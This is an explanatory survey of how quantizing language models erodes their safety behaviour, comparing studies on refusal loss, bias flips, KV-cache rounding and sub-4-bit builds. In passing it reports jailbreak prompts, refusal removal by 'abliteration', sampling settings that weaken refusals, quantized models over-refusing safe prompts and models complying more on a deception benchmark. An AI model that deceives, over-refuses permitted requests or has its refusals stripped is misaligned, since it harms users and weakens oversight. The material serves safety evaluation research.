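# Uneven safety loss in quantized language models: very low bit widths, languages other than English, and long inputs

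## What does quantization change in a model, and how is lost safety measured?

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Developers normally publish the weights at 16 bits each, in the BF16 or FP16 format, which counts as full precision. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and faster but introduces rounding error. The program llama.cpp is widely used to run models on ordinary computers. According to the documentation for its conversion tool, *quantize*, the 8-billion-weight model Llama-3.1-8B shrinks from 14.96 GiB at 16 bits to 4.58 GiB in a common 4-bit format and generates text about two and a half times as fast.

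Chat models are also trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers test that behaviour before a release, but they run the tests on the full-precision model, as Ferrara notes in *QuantiBias* (2026), so a person who downloads a quantized build (a compressed version) often runs a model whose refusals nobody has tested. Studies report that quantization damages refusal behaviour more at very low bit widths, in languages other than English, and on long inputs.

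### Rounding to a grid

The simplest quantizer lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of the weights and moves each weight to the nearest grid point. With b bits there are 2^b points and therefore 2^b − 1 gaps between them. If the weights run from −1 to 1, the step from one point to the next is 2/(2^b − 1). Take a weight of 0.10 and see where it lands:

| Bits | Grid points | Step | Stored value of 0.10 | Error variance (step²/12) |
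|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.098 | 0.000005 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.13 | 0.067 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.143 | 0.0068 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.037 |

At 8 bits the change is negligible. At 2 bits the weight has more than tripled.

The last column rests on a standard approximation, which Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, sets out for the formats of llama.cpp: if the errors spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step, their variance is the step squared over 12. The usual rule of thumb is that each bit removed multiplies this variance by about four. In the low range the true factor is higher, because the number of gaps goes from 15 to 7 to 3, which is worse than halving. Dropping from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the variance by 4.6, and dropping from 3 to 2 multiplies it by 5.4. (The even-spread assumption is itself shaky when only four grid points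 remain, so the bottom row is a rough figure.)

The range of the weights matters as much as the bit count. Suppose one weight equals 1 and all its neighbours lie between −0.1 and 0.1. On the 4-bit grid above, every neighbour is rounded to either −0.067 or 0.067, and thirteen of the sixteen grid points go unused. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes the common remedy of dividing the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only in its own block. Storing one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is one reason a "4-bit" file can measure closer to 5 bits per weight.

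### Weights, activations and the KV cache

Weight-only quantization, which is mainly what llama.cpp does, rounds the weights once, before anyone uses the model, so the error in the weights is the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results that a model computes for each input. Rounding them as well lets a chip multiply in low precision, but the error then varies with the input. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both.

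To produce its next token, a model consults all the earlier ones through the KV cache, which stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, for each of them. The cache therefore grows with the length of the input. For the 175-billion-weight model OPT-175B, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, put it at about 9 GB for only 2,048 tokens, compared with 63 GB for the weights at 3 bits. Quantizing the cache can do damage even if every weight stays at 16 bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou explain in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) that it adds rounding error to every attention score, the number that determines how strongly one token draws on another. The choice of scale also matters here, because a single scale for a whole layer has to cover a few outlier channels, which are vector coordinates with unusually wide ranges.

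A label such as "4-bit model" doesn't show which part of the model was rounded. One such model may have rounded weights and another a rounded cache, and the two may not fail in the same way.

### The common methods

Plain rounding to the nearest grid point remains the baseline. The better methods try to put the error where it does the least harm.

GPTQ, a method from Frantar and colleagues, rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After rounding each column, it adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output on sample text close to the original. Quantizing OPT-175B to 3 bits with plain rounding raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.34 to about 7,300. GPTQ raised it only to 8.68.

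*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 0.1% and 1% of a model's weights matter far more than the others. It finds them by the size of the activations they multiply, because the size of the weights themselves is a poor guide. AWQ multiplies the important weights by some factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. The grid step hardly changes, so the error on those weights shrinks by roughly that factor. In OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, doubling the top 1% of weights cut perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 at full precision.

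Dettmers and colleagues developed NF4, the 4-bit format in the software library bitsandbytes. Trained weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so NF4 spaces its 16 levels unevenly, closer together near zero and farther apart towards the edges, so that each level represents about the same number of weights. It quantizes weights in blocks of 64 and needs no sample text.

In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) proposed FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, on behalf of NVIDIA, Arm and Intel. Each number includes an exponent, so the values FP8 can represent are close together near zero and farther apart away from it. In the E4M3 variant, meant for weights and activations, the largest values are 32 apart, from 256 to 448. In their test on a 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 model, rounding both weights and activations to evenly spaced 8-bit integers raised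 perplexity from 8.51 to 10.29, while rounding them to E4M3 gave 8.41.

GGUF is the file format that llama.cpp reads, not a quantization algorithm. It supports a family of schemes whose names include a nominal bit width. The older ones, such as Q4_0 and Q8_0, use blocks of 32 weights. The newer "K-quants", such as Q4_K_M, group 256 weights into a super-block with several scales. A final S, M or L in the name stands for a small, medium or large variant.

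GPTQ and AWQ both depend on calibration data, which is text run through the model to work out which weights to preserve most accurately. For GGUF files, this step is optional. Users can compute an "importance matrix" from sample text, which the llama.cpp documentation highly recommends and the documentation for Qwen, a family of open models, suggests if the error is still too large. Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 random extracts from crawled websites, which were not chosen to include harmful requests or refusals. Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ can fit its sample too closely and distort the model on other kinds of text. They present AWQ as less prone to this because it uses only the average magnitude per channel from the text. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports eight comparisons of two methods in which only the random seed for picking the calibration sample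 varied. In seven of them, changing the seed changed the result by at least as much as the difference between the methods.

Designers have mostly judged these methods by perplexity and accuracy. Frantar and colleagues noted this in 2022 and called for a separate study of effects on bias. Quantization also reduces accuracy more on some tests than on others. Kurt tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in thirteen GGUF formats. In the harshest, Q3_K_S, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.6 to 68.3, while the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell only from 72.5 to 71.9. Both tests used the same quantized weights, and so the same rounding errors. There is no obvious reason to expect refusals to behave like one of these tests rather than the other, so researchers have to measure them directly.

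### Counting refusals

A typical safety test sends a model a fixed list of harmful requests and sorts the replies. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer. In badly compressed models, the two rates do not add up to 100% because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers.

*N-GLARE* (2025) describes the two usual ways to classify a model's replies. One counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The other uses a guard model, a second model trained to spot harmful text, to label the reply safe or unsafe. Phrase matching takes little compute, but it misses refusals in unusual words and wrongly counts a reply as a refusal if it apologises and then helps. A judge model reads the whole reply and does better, but it also makes errors. In *Quality Is Not a Safety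 Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) had a second judge relabel 11,470 replies, and it agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. The study also flags any build for which the refusal rates from the judge and from phrase matching differ by 20 points or more.

Both rates describe one model at a time, while the conditional flip rate compares a quantized model with its full-precision original. Xu and colleagues define it as the share of requests refused by the original that the quantized model complies with. It excludes requests that the original already answered, so it measures only the refusals that quantization removed. This rate can change when customary checks such as perplexity barely change. With a 4-bit KV cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on one standard list of harmful requests, while its perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.03.

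### Flips that cancel

A comparison request by request is worth the trouble because an average can stand still while many answers change. Imagine 100 harmful requests, with these results:

| | Quantized model refuses | Quantized model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model refuses | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Full-precision model complies | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The refusal rate is 80% both before and after quantization, but 20 of the 100 responses changed. The model now answers ten of the 80 requests it used to refuse, a conditional flip rate of 12.5%, and refuses ten that it used to answer. Reporting only the refusal rate would hide these changes. The ten new refusals don't make up for the ten new answers if those answers include the most dangerous ones.

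*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "flips" to the study of compressed language models, for answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right in similar numbers. In an example from *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a GPTQ build and an AWQ build of one model differ by 0.58 points in accuracy, but 17.66% of their answers differ in correctness, with 9.12% going from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right.

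The largest demonstration on a safety-related behaviour concerns social bias. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten chat models with five quantized versions of each on 13 bias datasets. Where the overall bias score showed no statistically significant change, 13 to 14% of responses on two multiple-choice datasets still flipped between biased and unbiased, as did 21% on a dataset of multi-turn conversations. The multiple-choice figures are firmer because scoring them takes no judge model. The researchers scored free text with Llama Guard 3, which reported too many changes on some datasets in their own checks. All the tests were in English.

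Changes in bias that cancel out overall can still leave some groups facing more bias. Across the quantized builds of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased responses about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%. In individual builds, the changes reached −14.1% and +18.6%.

Hua and colleagues also found that answers flipped more often when the model was undecided. They measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the available options, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (undecided). Responses above 0.66 flipped 10 to 20% of the time, and those below 0.33 flipped less than 2% of the time on most datasets. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) similarly ties the number of changed decisions to the number of near-ties. Rounding changes every option's score slightly, which is enough to change the answer only if the top two scores were already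 close. Coarser rounding has a larger effect, and 4-bit methods shifted an overall bias score significantly in 9 to 13% of cases, against about 2% for plain 8-bit rounding. If refusals follow the same pattern, the first ones lost will be those the original model only narrowly preferred, and a test made up of blatant requests could miss them. Extending these results from bias tests to refusals is an inference, though a natural one.

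Flip counts can include changes that quantization didn't cause. Chat models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Ferrara sampled five answers per prompt from a 27-billion-weight Qwen model and checked whether any endorsed a stereotype. Between full precision and the builds from 8 down to 4 nominal bits, the result changed on 9 to 13% of prompts, which is about what sampling alone would produce. Hua and colleagues and Xu and colleagues avoid this by turning the randomness off. If a study leaves it on, its flip rate means little without a repeat run of the full-precision model for comparison.

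### Too little refusal, too much, and nonsense

A quantized model can go wrong by answering harmful requests, by refusing harmless ones, or by ceasing to make sense, and a single score can mix these up. A higher refusal rate, for example, may only reflect more refusals of harmless requests. The benchmark XSTest checks for this with pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that sound alike. The model Yi-9B lost the ability to tell the two apart when Xu and colleagues quantized its KV cache to 2 bits. False refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, and 54.9% of the original refusals of unsafe prompts turned into compliance.

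Incoherent replies are the easiest to misread as a loss of safety, because gibberish contains no refusal. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B 450 unsafe requests and used a judge model to decide whether each reply fulfilled the request. They also split each reply into overlapping runs of three (3-grams) and marked it incoherent if more than 30% of the runs were repeats. The share of replies judged to fulfill the request rose from 56.67% at full precision to 77.56% with 4-bit integer weights, but the incoherent share also rose, from 3.11% to 42%, so the first increase may overstate the loss of safety. For example, one reply to a request for a cruel insult just kept returning to the word "insinuating".

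Together, the two sets of figures imply that the share of replies that were both coherent and compliant rose by at most about 4.5 percentage points, compared with the headline rise of 21. If 42% of the quantized model's replies were incoherent, at most 58% were both coherent and compliant. At full precision, at least 53.6% were both, even if every incoherent reply had counted as compliant. Most of the apparent loss of safety here is therefore a loss of the ability to write coherently, although some repetitive replies may still contain usable harmful content and the 30% cut-off is a matter of judgement.

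The opposite error can occur in bias tests. A heavily compressed model asked to continue a prejudiced article may only copy the opening, and a judge model can mistake the copy for endorsement. Ferrara therefore puts these "echoes", answers that add fewer than 60 letters to the prompt, in a separate category.

An ordinary quality check can miss quantized models that have become less safe. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and format and sorted the failures by how quality and refusals changed together. In some builds both collapsed, which a quality check does catch. Kadadekar calls a build "over-refusal" if quality fell by at least 5 points while refusals rose by at least 5, and "hidden danger" if quality stayed within 2 points of the original, or improved, while refusals fell by at least 10. Nine of the 51 were hidden dangers. A more careful reading of the quality scores would not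 have found them reliably either, because each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure was positively correlated in some models and negatively in others.

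## Do four-bit models keep their safety behaviour?

Four bits per weight is the usual moderate setting for people who run models on their own hardware. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues found that 4-bit models largely kept the trustworthiness of their originals. Two studies from 2026 looked at harmful requests in particular and reached almost opposite conclusions.

### Two studies of the same setting

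Kadadekar tested six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights, in formats that included Q4_K_M, 4-bit AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from the research project behind the paper, every build received 100 plainly harmful requests and 120 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals). The project turned random sampling off. The table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, when the project counted refusals by matching stock phrases.

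| Model | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −4.1 | −24.5 | −47.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | −3.6 | no build | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −10.0 | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.4 | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.4 | −14 | −19 |

All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds refused less often. Seven are "hidden dangers" in Kadadekar's sense, because their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points while their quality scores held steady or improved. The other four are the Qwen builds. Quality fell by about 13 points in the two smaller ones, so an ordinary quality check would have flagged them. The Q4_K_M builds lost at most 10 points by the same refusal count, and when a judge model was used to assess the replies instead, no build's result changed by more than 2.7 points.

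Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families at full precision, as 8-bit GPTQ builds and as 4-bit AWQ builds. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. A panel of six judge models scored about 322,000 responses across 161 configurations. In seven of the nine models, the attack success rate at 4 bits was no higher than at full precision. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose rate nearly doubled, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

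Kadadekar's results conflict with Prasad and Pal's on 4-bit AWQ, which reduced refusals in all five of Kadadekar's builds but left seven of Prasad and Pal's nine models no worse. Prasad and Pal used GPTQ only at 8 bits, so their GPTQ results don't contradict the losses Kadadekar found with 4-bit GPTQ.

### How firm are the large losses?

Banterhearts measured the losses of 12 to 68 points by matching responses against about 15 refusal phrases, and part of the measured loss is only a change of wording. After quantization, the small Llama models often replaced their usual "I can't assist with" with variants such as "I can't fulfill that". Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) also gives the judge model's count for five of the builds. By that count, the loss for Llama 3.2 1B shrinks from 61.8 to 37.4 points under AWQ and from 68.2 to 44.3 under GPTQ, and the loss for Phi-2 shrinks from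 55.5 to 28.1. For Llama 3.2 3B, the two methods nearly agree, at 21 to 23 points. Phrase matching therefore overstates the damage in some builds, but the judge model's losses of 22 to 44 points are still far larger than any it measured in the Q4_K_M builds.

Phrase matching can also hide damage. Kadadekar had no full-precision version of the two 7B models, so used 8-bit builds as their baseline. For Mistral 7B at 8 bits, phrase matching found a refusal rate of 23.6%, while the judge found 91.3%. Phrase matching could therefore show a loss of at most 23.6 points. Kadadekar's summary lists judge-scored changes of up to 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, larger than in any of the five builds above, and Banterhearts traces these maxima to Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. The Mistral builds may therefore have lost many more refusals than the table suggests. Their phrase-matching losses alone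 are weak evidence, since both are below 18.3 points, which Banterhearts gives as the smallest change its tests can detect.

*Conclusive Report 134-137*, also from Banterhearts, puts the agreement between automated classifiers and judge models at a kappa of 0.147, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. (The statistic is harsh on models that refuse nearly everything, because two scorers would then agree most of the time by chance.)

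A more serious problem is that the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in different software from the baselines they were compared with. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds, including the full-precision baselines, in Ollama, which uses llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Transformers, a Hugging Face library. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026) acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the software.

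Some of the other scores suggest that the switch of program matters. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, Phi-2 rose from 8% at full precision to 71% under GPTQ, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B rose from 37% to 70%. Rounding doesn't add scientific knowledge to a model, and Banterhearts attributes the jumps to formatting, because the quantized builds happened to answer in a form the scoring script could read. If the switch of program contributed to such a large change in the form of the answers, it could have changed refusals too. Running the full-precision models in Transformers and counting their refusals would show how much of the loss comes from quantization.

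The quality scores used to label some of these builds "hidden" dangers are also doubtful. Llama 3.2 1B gained 26 points under AWQ and 27 under GPTQ on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording a reply reproduces. Banterhearts calls these gains artefacts of degenerate output. The share of distinct four-word runs in the model's text fell from 99.6% to 84.8% under GPTQ, so the model was repeating itself in ways that happened to match the reference texts. The project's safety report instead attributes the gains to long answers to harmful requests replacing short refusals. That explanation fails because the quality scores come from a separate set of ordinary tasks, such as summarization and coding. A check for repetition might have flagged the worst build, so its danger was less hidden than the label implies. The drop in refusals was measured separately and doesn't depend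 on the quality scores.

### Size, alignment and age

Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. Kadadekar tested two families at two sizes each, and the larger model lost less in both, as measured by phrase matching. With AWQ, Llama lost 62 points at 1B and 23 at 3B, and Qwen lost about 25 at 1.5B and 14 at 7B. The GPTQ losses follow the same order. Ferrara's 27-billion-weight Qwen model also fits the pattern, since quantizing it to as few as 4 nominal bits changed its answers on stereotypes no more than sampling noise did.

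Still, four-bit quantization doesn't always make a small model much less safe. Agnihotri and colleagues found that quantizing Qwen3-1.7B with AWQ raised the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled by less than 4 percentage points, compared with 21 for plain 4-bit rounding. And if the judge's verdict on Mistral is correct, having 7 billion weights doesn't guarantee safety.

Prasad and Pal's explanation is that quantization mainly hurts models with weak alignment, but Kadadekar's results do not fit this. According to the judge, Llama 3.2 1B refused every harmful request at full precision but only 62.6% of them under AWQ. Either refusing reliably at full precision protects a model less than Prasad and Pal suggest, or something other than quantization caused part of the drop.

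The age of the models doesn't fully explain the results either. Kadadekar's six models all date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may have had better safety training. But SmolLM3-3B, the model that clearly failed in Prasad and Pal's tests, came out in 2025.

### Builds that share only a label

Two 4-bit AWQ builds of the same model can differ because they were made with different settings. Kadadekar used the default settings and calibrated both AWQ and GPTQ on 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These articles contain no chats or refusals, so the algorithm could treat weights that matter mainly for refusing as unimportant. Calibrating on chat data may produce a safer build, a hypothesis that Banterhearts lists as a follow-up experiment.

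Q4_K_M is also larger than AWQ and GPTQ because it gives extra bits to the more important parts of the model. Banterhearts puts it at 4.85 bits per weight and the other two at about 4.0. This difference can't be the main reason for the losses, because Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate, measured by phrase matching, fell 13.6 points in the Q3_K_S format, at about 3.4 bits, compared with 61.8 points under AWQ.

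Agnihotri and colleagues compared methods more cleanly by applying both AWQ and plain 4-bit integer rounding to Qwen3-4B. They gave each version 300 prompts per test, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the replies. The full-precision model fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests, the AWQ build 11.0% and the plainly rounded build 19.0%. On DeceptionBench, which asks a model to deceive someone, the rates were 42.7%, 45.3% and 53.7%. With only 300 prompts, the 4-point rise on unsafe requests after plain rounding could easily be chance, but the 11-point rise on DeceptionBench is harder to attribute to chance. DeceptionBench prompts are subtler and often morally grey, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that this makes the behaviour more sensitive to quantization. That would fit the link between near-ties and flipped answers in the bias tests.

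No single 4-bit method is safest for every model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B: AWQ; QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded; and QuIP#, which smooths out unusually large weights and then rounds groups of weights together. To get prompts hard enough to tell the versions apart, they had GPT-4o estimate ten times how likely a model was to decline each question in an existing safety test. They dropped every question with an average below 50 out of 100 and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 1,067 questions. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

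| Model | Full precision | AWQ | QUIK | QuIP# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 89.5 | 93.3 | 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.8 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 79.5 |

QUIK did best on Llama and worst on Mistral. A developer who chose QUIK for Mistral because of the Llama result would have lowered its score by more than 8 points.

The scoring behind these figures is better than most. Five linguists also rated the Llama model's replies, and marked 7.4% as unsafe at full precision and 7.8% under QUIK. The judge model, Gemma 2 27B, agreed with the linguists on 92% of replies.

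The losses in this study are also modest, between zero and 9 points, and much closer to Prasad and Pal's results than to Kadadekar's. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also reports small losses in English. AWQ raised one model's attack success rate by 0.4 points on Do-Not-Answer, a list of 939 requests that a model should decline, and by 1.3 points on another list, HEx-PHI. These figures do not cover the study's Korean and Arabic tests.

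### Different prompts and different scores

Easy prompts can hide a loss in safety. With AWQ, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.6 points on the original safety test, but 3.6 points on the harder prompts that Kharinaev and colleagues selected from it.

Multiple-choice tests can miss a loss of safety. Kharinaev and colleagues tested an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, altered to remove its tendency to refuse. The original gave safe replies to 93.1% of the hard prompts, and the altered version to 63.3%. Yet both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about safety, so the altered model could still recognise safe answers. A quantized model may likewise pass such a test and still help with harmful requests.

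The two 2026 studies also use different measures, with Kadadekar counting refusals and Prasad and Pal counting successful attacks. Refusals can fall without an equal rise in harmful answers if some replies are incoherent, which is likely for Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ because its text is repetitive. This could explain some of the gap between the studies, but nobody has scored the same replies both ways to find out how much.

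Results also vary with the judge. When Agnihotri and colleagues used a different judge, one trained for the list of unsafe requests, Qwen3-4B fulfilled 35.9% of requests at full precision and 44.1% with 4-bit integer weights, compared with 14.7% and 19.0% in the earlier test. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. The quantized model fulfilled more unsafe requests in both tests, but comparing the full-precision figure from one test with the 4-bit figure from the other would give either a rise of 29 percentage points or a fall of 17.

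### Sampling and retraining

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most alarming figures for 4-bit models, but they are easy to misread because they come from different sampling settings. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 0.3% of harmful requests at full precision with ordinary settings, and 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ quantization in a test that changes the settings to weaken refusals. At a temperature of 0.95, the full-precision model already answered 29.8%. The like-for-like rise from quantization is therefore 12.6 points, less than half the rise caused by the sampling settings alone. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, the settings made almost no difference at full precision, and AWQ then raised the rate from 9.4% to 17.9%.

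Even the smaller rise may not come from rounding alone. Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ at 8 bits, where Llama-2 answered 39.1% of the requests, so nearly three-quarters of the rise was already present at that precision. Rounding error at 8 bits is so small that the model should be nearly indistinguishable from its original. This suggests another cause, perhaps chance variation in the sampled answers or a difference in how the original and quantized models were run.

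The other three methods in the study retrain the model, and Chen and colleagues retrained it on only ten example conversations. One method, QLoRA, trains a small set of added weights on top of a quantized model. It raised Llama-2's attack success rate to 42.3% with ten harmless examples and to 85.3% with ten harmful ones. The 8-bit versions were almost as bad, at 41.7% and 83.2%.

Retraining is the more likely cause in these cases. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the two causes by retraining models on text they had written themselves. These models went through the same quantization and training steps but learned little new, and they lost far less safety than models retrained on new data. Chen and colleagues' retraining results are therefore a warning to people who customise quantized models, but they are little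 evidence of risk for people who only download them.

Retraining can also restore a quantized model's safety. Chen and colleagues use the original model's responses to teach the quantized model which answers to prefer, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that the retrained models are about as safe as the originals.

Sampling settings can do so much damage that they might also make quantization more dangerous, and Prasad and Pal designed their study to test this. If quantization alone added 4 points to a model's attack success rate and a high temperature alone added 3, for example, two independent effects would add 7 together. Prasad and Pal calculated an index of whether the combination did more harm than the sum of the separate effects. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, mostly below zero, where the combination does less harm than the sum. Quantization and temperature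 did not systematically compound in their models.

Higher temperature did make individual decisions less stable. At a temperature of 1.0, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, although average attack success changed only modestly. This instability also occurs without quantization. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of flipped decisions rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. If a user can repeat a request until the model complies, unstable decisions are a risk even when the average doesn't change.

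### Inside the builds that failed

Developers may not be able to detect the damage from quantization by examining the part of a model that produces refusals. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. The abliterated Llama model that Kharinaev and colleagues tested has had this direction removed. Kadadekar measured how far quantization turned the direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, so the direction turned by about 14 degrees at most. This was true even of the Llama build that lost 68 points of refusal by phrase matching and 44 by the judge's count.

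The direction remained after quantization, even though many of the refusals disappeared. Harmful requests may still shift the activations in that direction, but by less. Kadadekar proposes measuring the strength of this signal as a next step.

Three other probes did no better at picking out the hidden dangers. One measured how uncertain the model was about its first word, and another measured how its confidence had drifted. The third measured rounding error in the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Those neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, which is a plausible cause of lost refusals, but the ratio was about the same in the hidden dangers as in the other builds.

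These failures are less informative than they seem. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) describes 5,100 runs through the models, but they cover only 17 versions, six of them unquantized originals. The comparison was also poor. Kadadekar asked whether the probes could separate hidden dangers from other builds, but the four remaining AWQ and GPTQ builds had also lost 14 to 48 points of refusal. By Kadadekar's definition, the only possible reason they weren't labelled hidden dangers is that their quality had dropped too. A probe that tracked lost refusals perfectly could therefore still have failed this test. The refusal direction barely moved in any build, including the worst, and this result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the labels.

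The wording of the refusals was a better guide. Builds that lost more refusals tended to begin their remaining ones in more varied ways (the correlation between the change in refusal rate and the change in the share of unique openings was −0.78). Kadadekar combined four such features into a screening score. It flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, and rated 23 of the 45 builds as low risk, but Kadadekar had tuned it on those same builds. Computing the score also requires the model's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those can count the refusals directly.

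## What happens below four bits?

People use fewer than four bits mainly to save memory. PrismML, a company that compresses models, reports in its release note *Announcing Bonsai 27B* that a model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 GB at 16 bits and 18 GB in a good 4-bit build, which is still too large for a phone and for most laptops. Below four bits, rounding error grows rapidly. Some behaviours break down suddenly in this range, while others decline gradually or barely change. Some files with "3-bit" in their names don't actually go below four bits.

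### A "3-bit" file can store four bits

A build's measured bits per weight is the total size of its stored weights, in bits, divided by the number of weights. PrismML's model page *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* lists a widely used "2-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B at 9.4 GB. That is about 75 billion bits for 27 billion weights, or 2.8 bits each. At two bits per weight, the file would be smaller than 7 GB.

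The difference arises because low-bit builds keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Ferrara found eight storage formats in one such build. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, used 2.13 bits per weight, the attention layers 3.55 and the output layer 4.53. The llama.cpp schemes set these widths based on errors measured on capability data, so there is no reason to expect them to protect the weights that matter for bias.

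Ferrara measured every build in the study this way:

| Nominal bits | Qwen3.6-27B, measured | Gemma-4-31B, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.51 | 8.51 |
| 6 | 7.63 | 7.17 |
| 5 | 5.96 | no build |
| 4 | 5.24 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 4.31 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 2.22 |
| 1.75 | 2.27 | no build |

Both "3-bit" builds store more than four bits per weight, so their good results don't show that these models work well at 3 bits. The two "2-bit" builds differ from each other by more than half a bit per weight.

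### Continuing a prejudiced article

Ferrara tested all these builds, along with the two full-precision originals and Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that PrismML made from Qwen3.6-27B. In one test, Ferrara instructed every build except the 4.90-bit Gemma to continue 160 articles whose openings express a stereotype, and collected five answers to each opening. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, labelled an answer a rebuttal if it challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype, and an endorsement if it asserted or relied on it. By Claude's labels, full-precision Qwen rebutted the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers and full-precision Gemma in 63.4%.

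At 4.0 measured bits and above, the rebuttal rate changed by between −1.1 and +4.4 percentage points from full precision. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in all four builds. The table shows changes from full precision in percentage points, except in the echoes column, which shows the share of all answers that only repeat the opening. "Continuing answers" excludes echoes.

| Build | Measured bits | Rebuttals, all answers | Echoes | Rebuttals, continuing answers | Endorsements, Claude | Endorsements, Gemini |
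|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.31 | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0 | +1.4 | +2.7 |
| Qwen | 2.79 | −24.8 | 26.1% | −3.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen | 2.27 | −53.7 | 53.0% | −19.7 | +0.3 | −7.5 |
| Bonsai | 1.13 | −28.4 | 5.6% | −25.0 | +20.4 | +17.4 |
| Gemma | 4.01 | +4.4 | 0.0% | +4.4 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma | 2.22 | −27.6 | 0.1% | −27.5 | +16.9 | +5.0 |

No build lies between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so the drop could start anywhere in that gap and could be sudden or gradual. Each model's own gap is wider, from 2.79 to 4.31 bits for Qwen and from 2.22 to 4.01 bits for Gemma.

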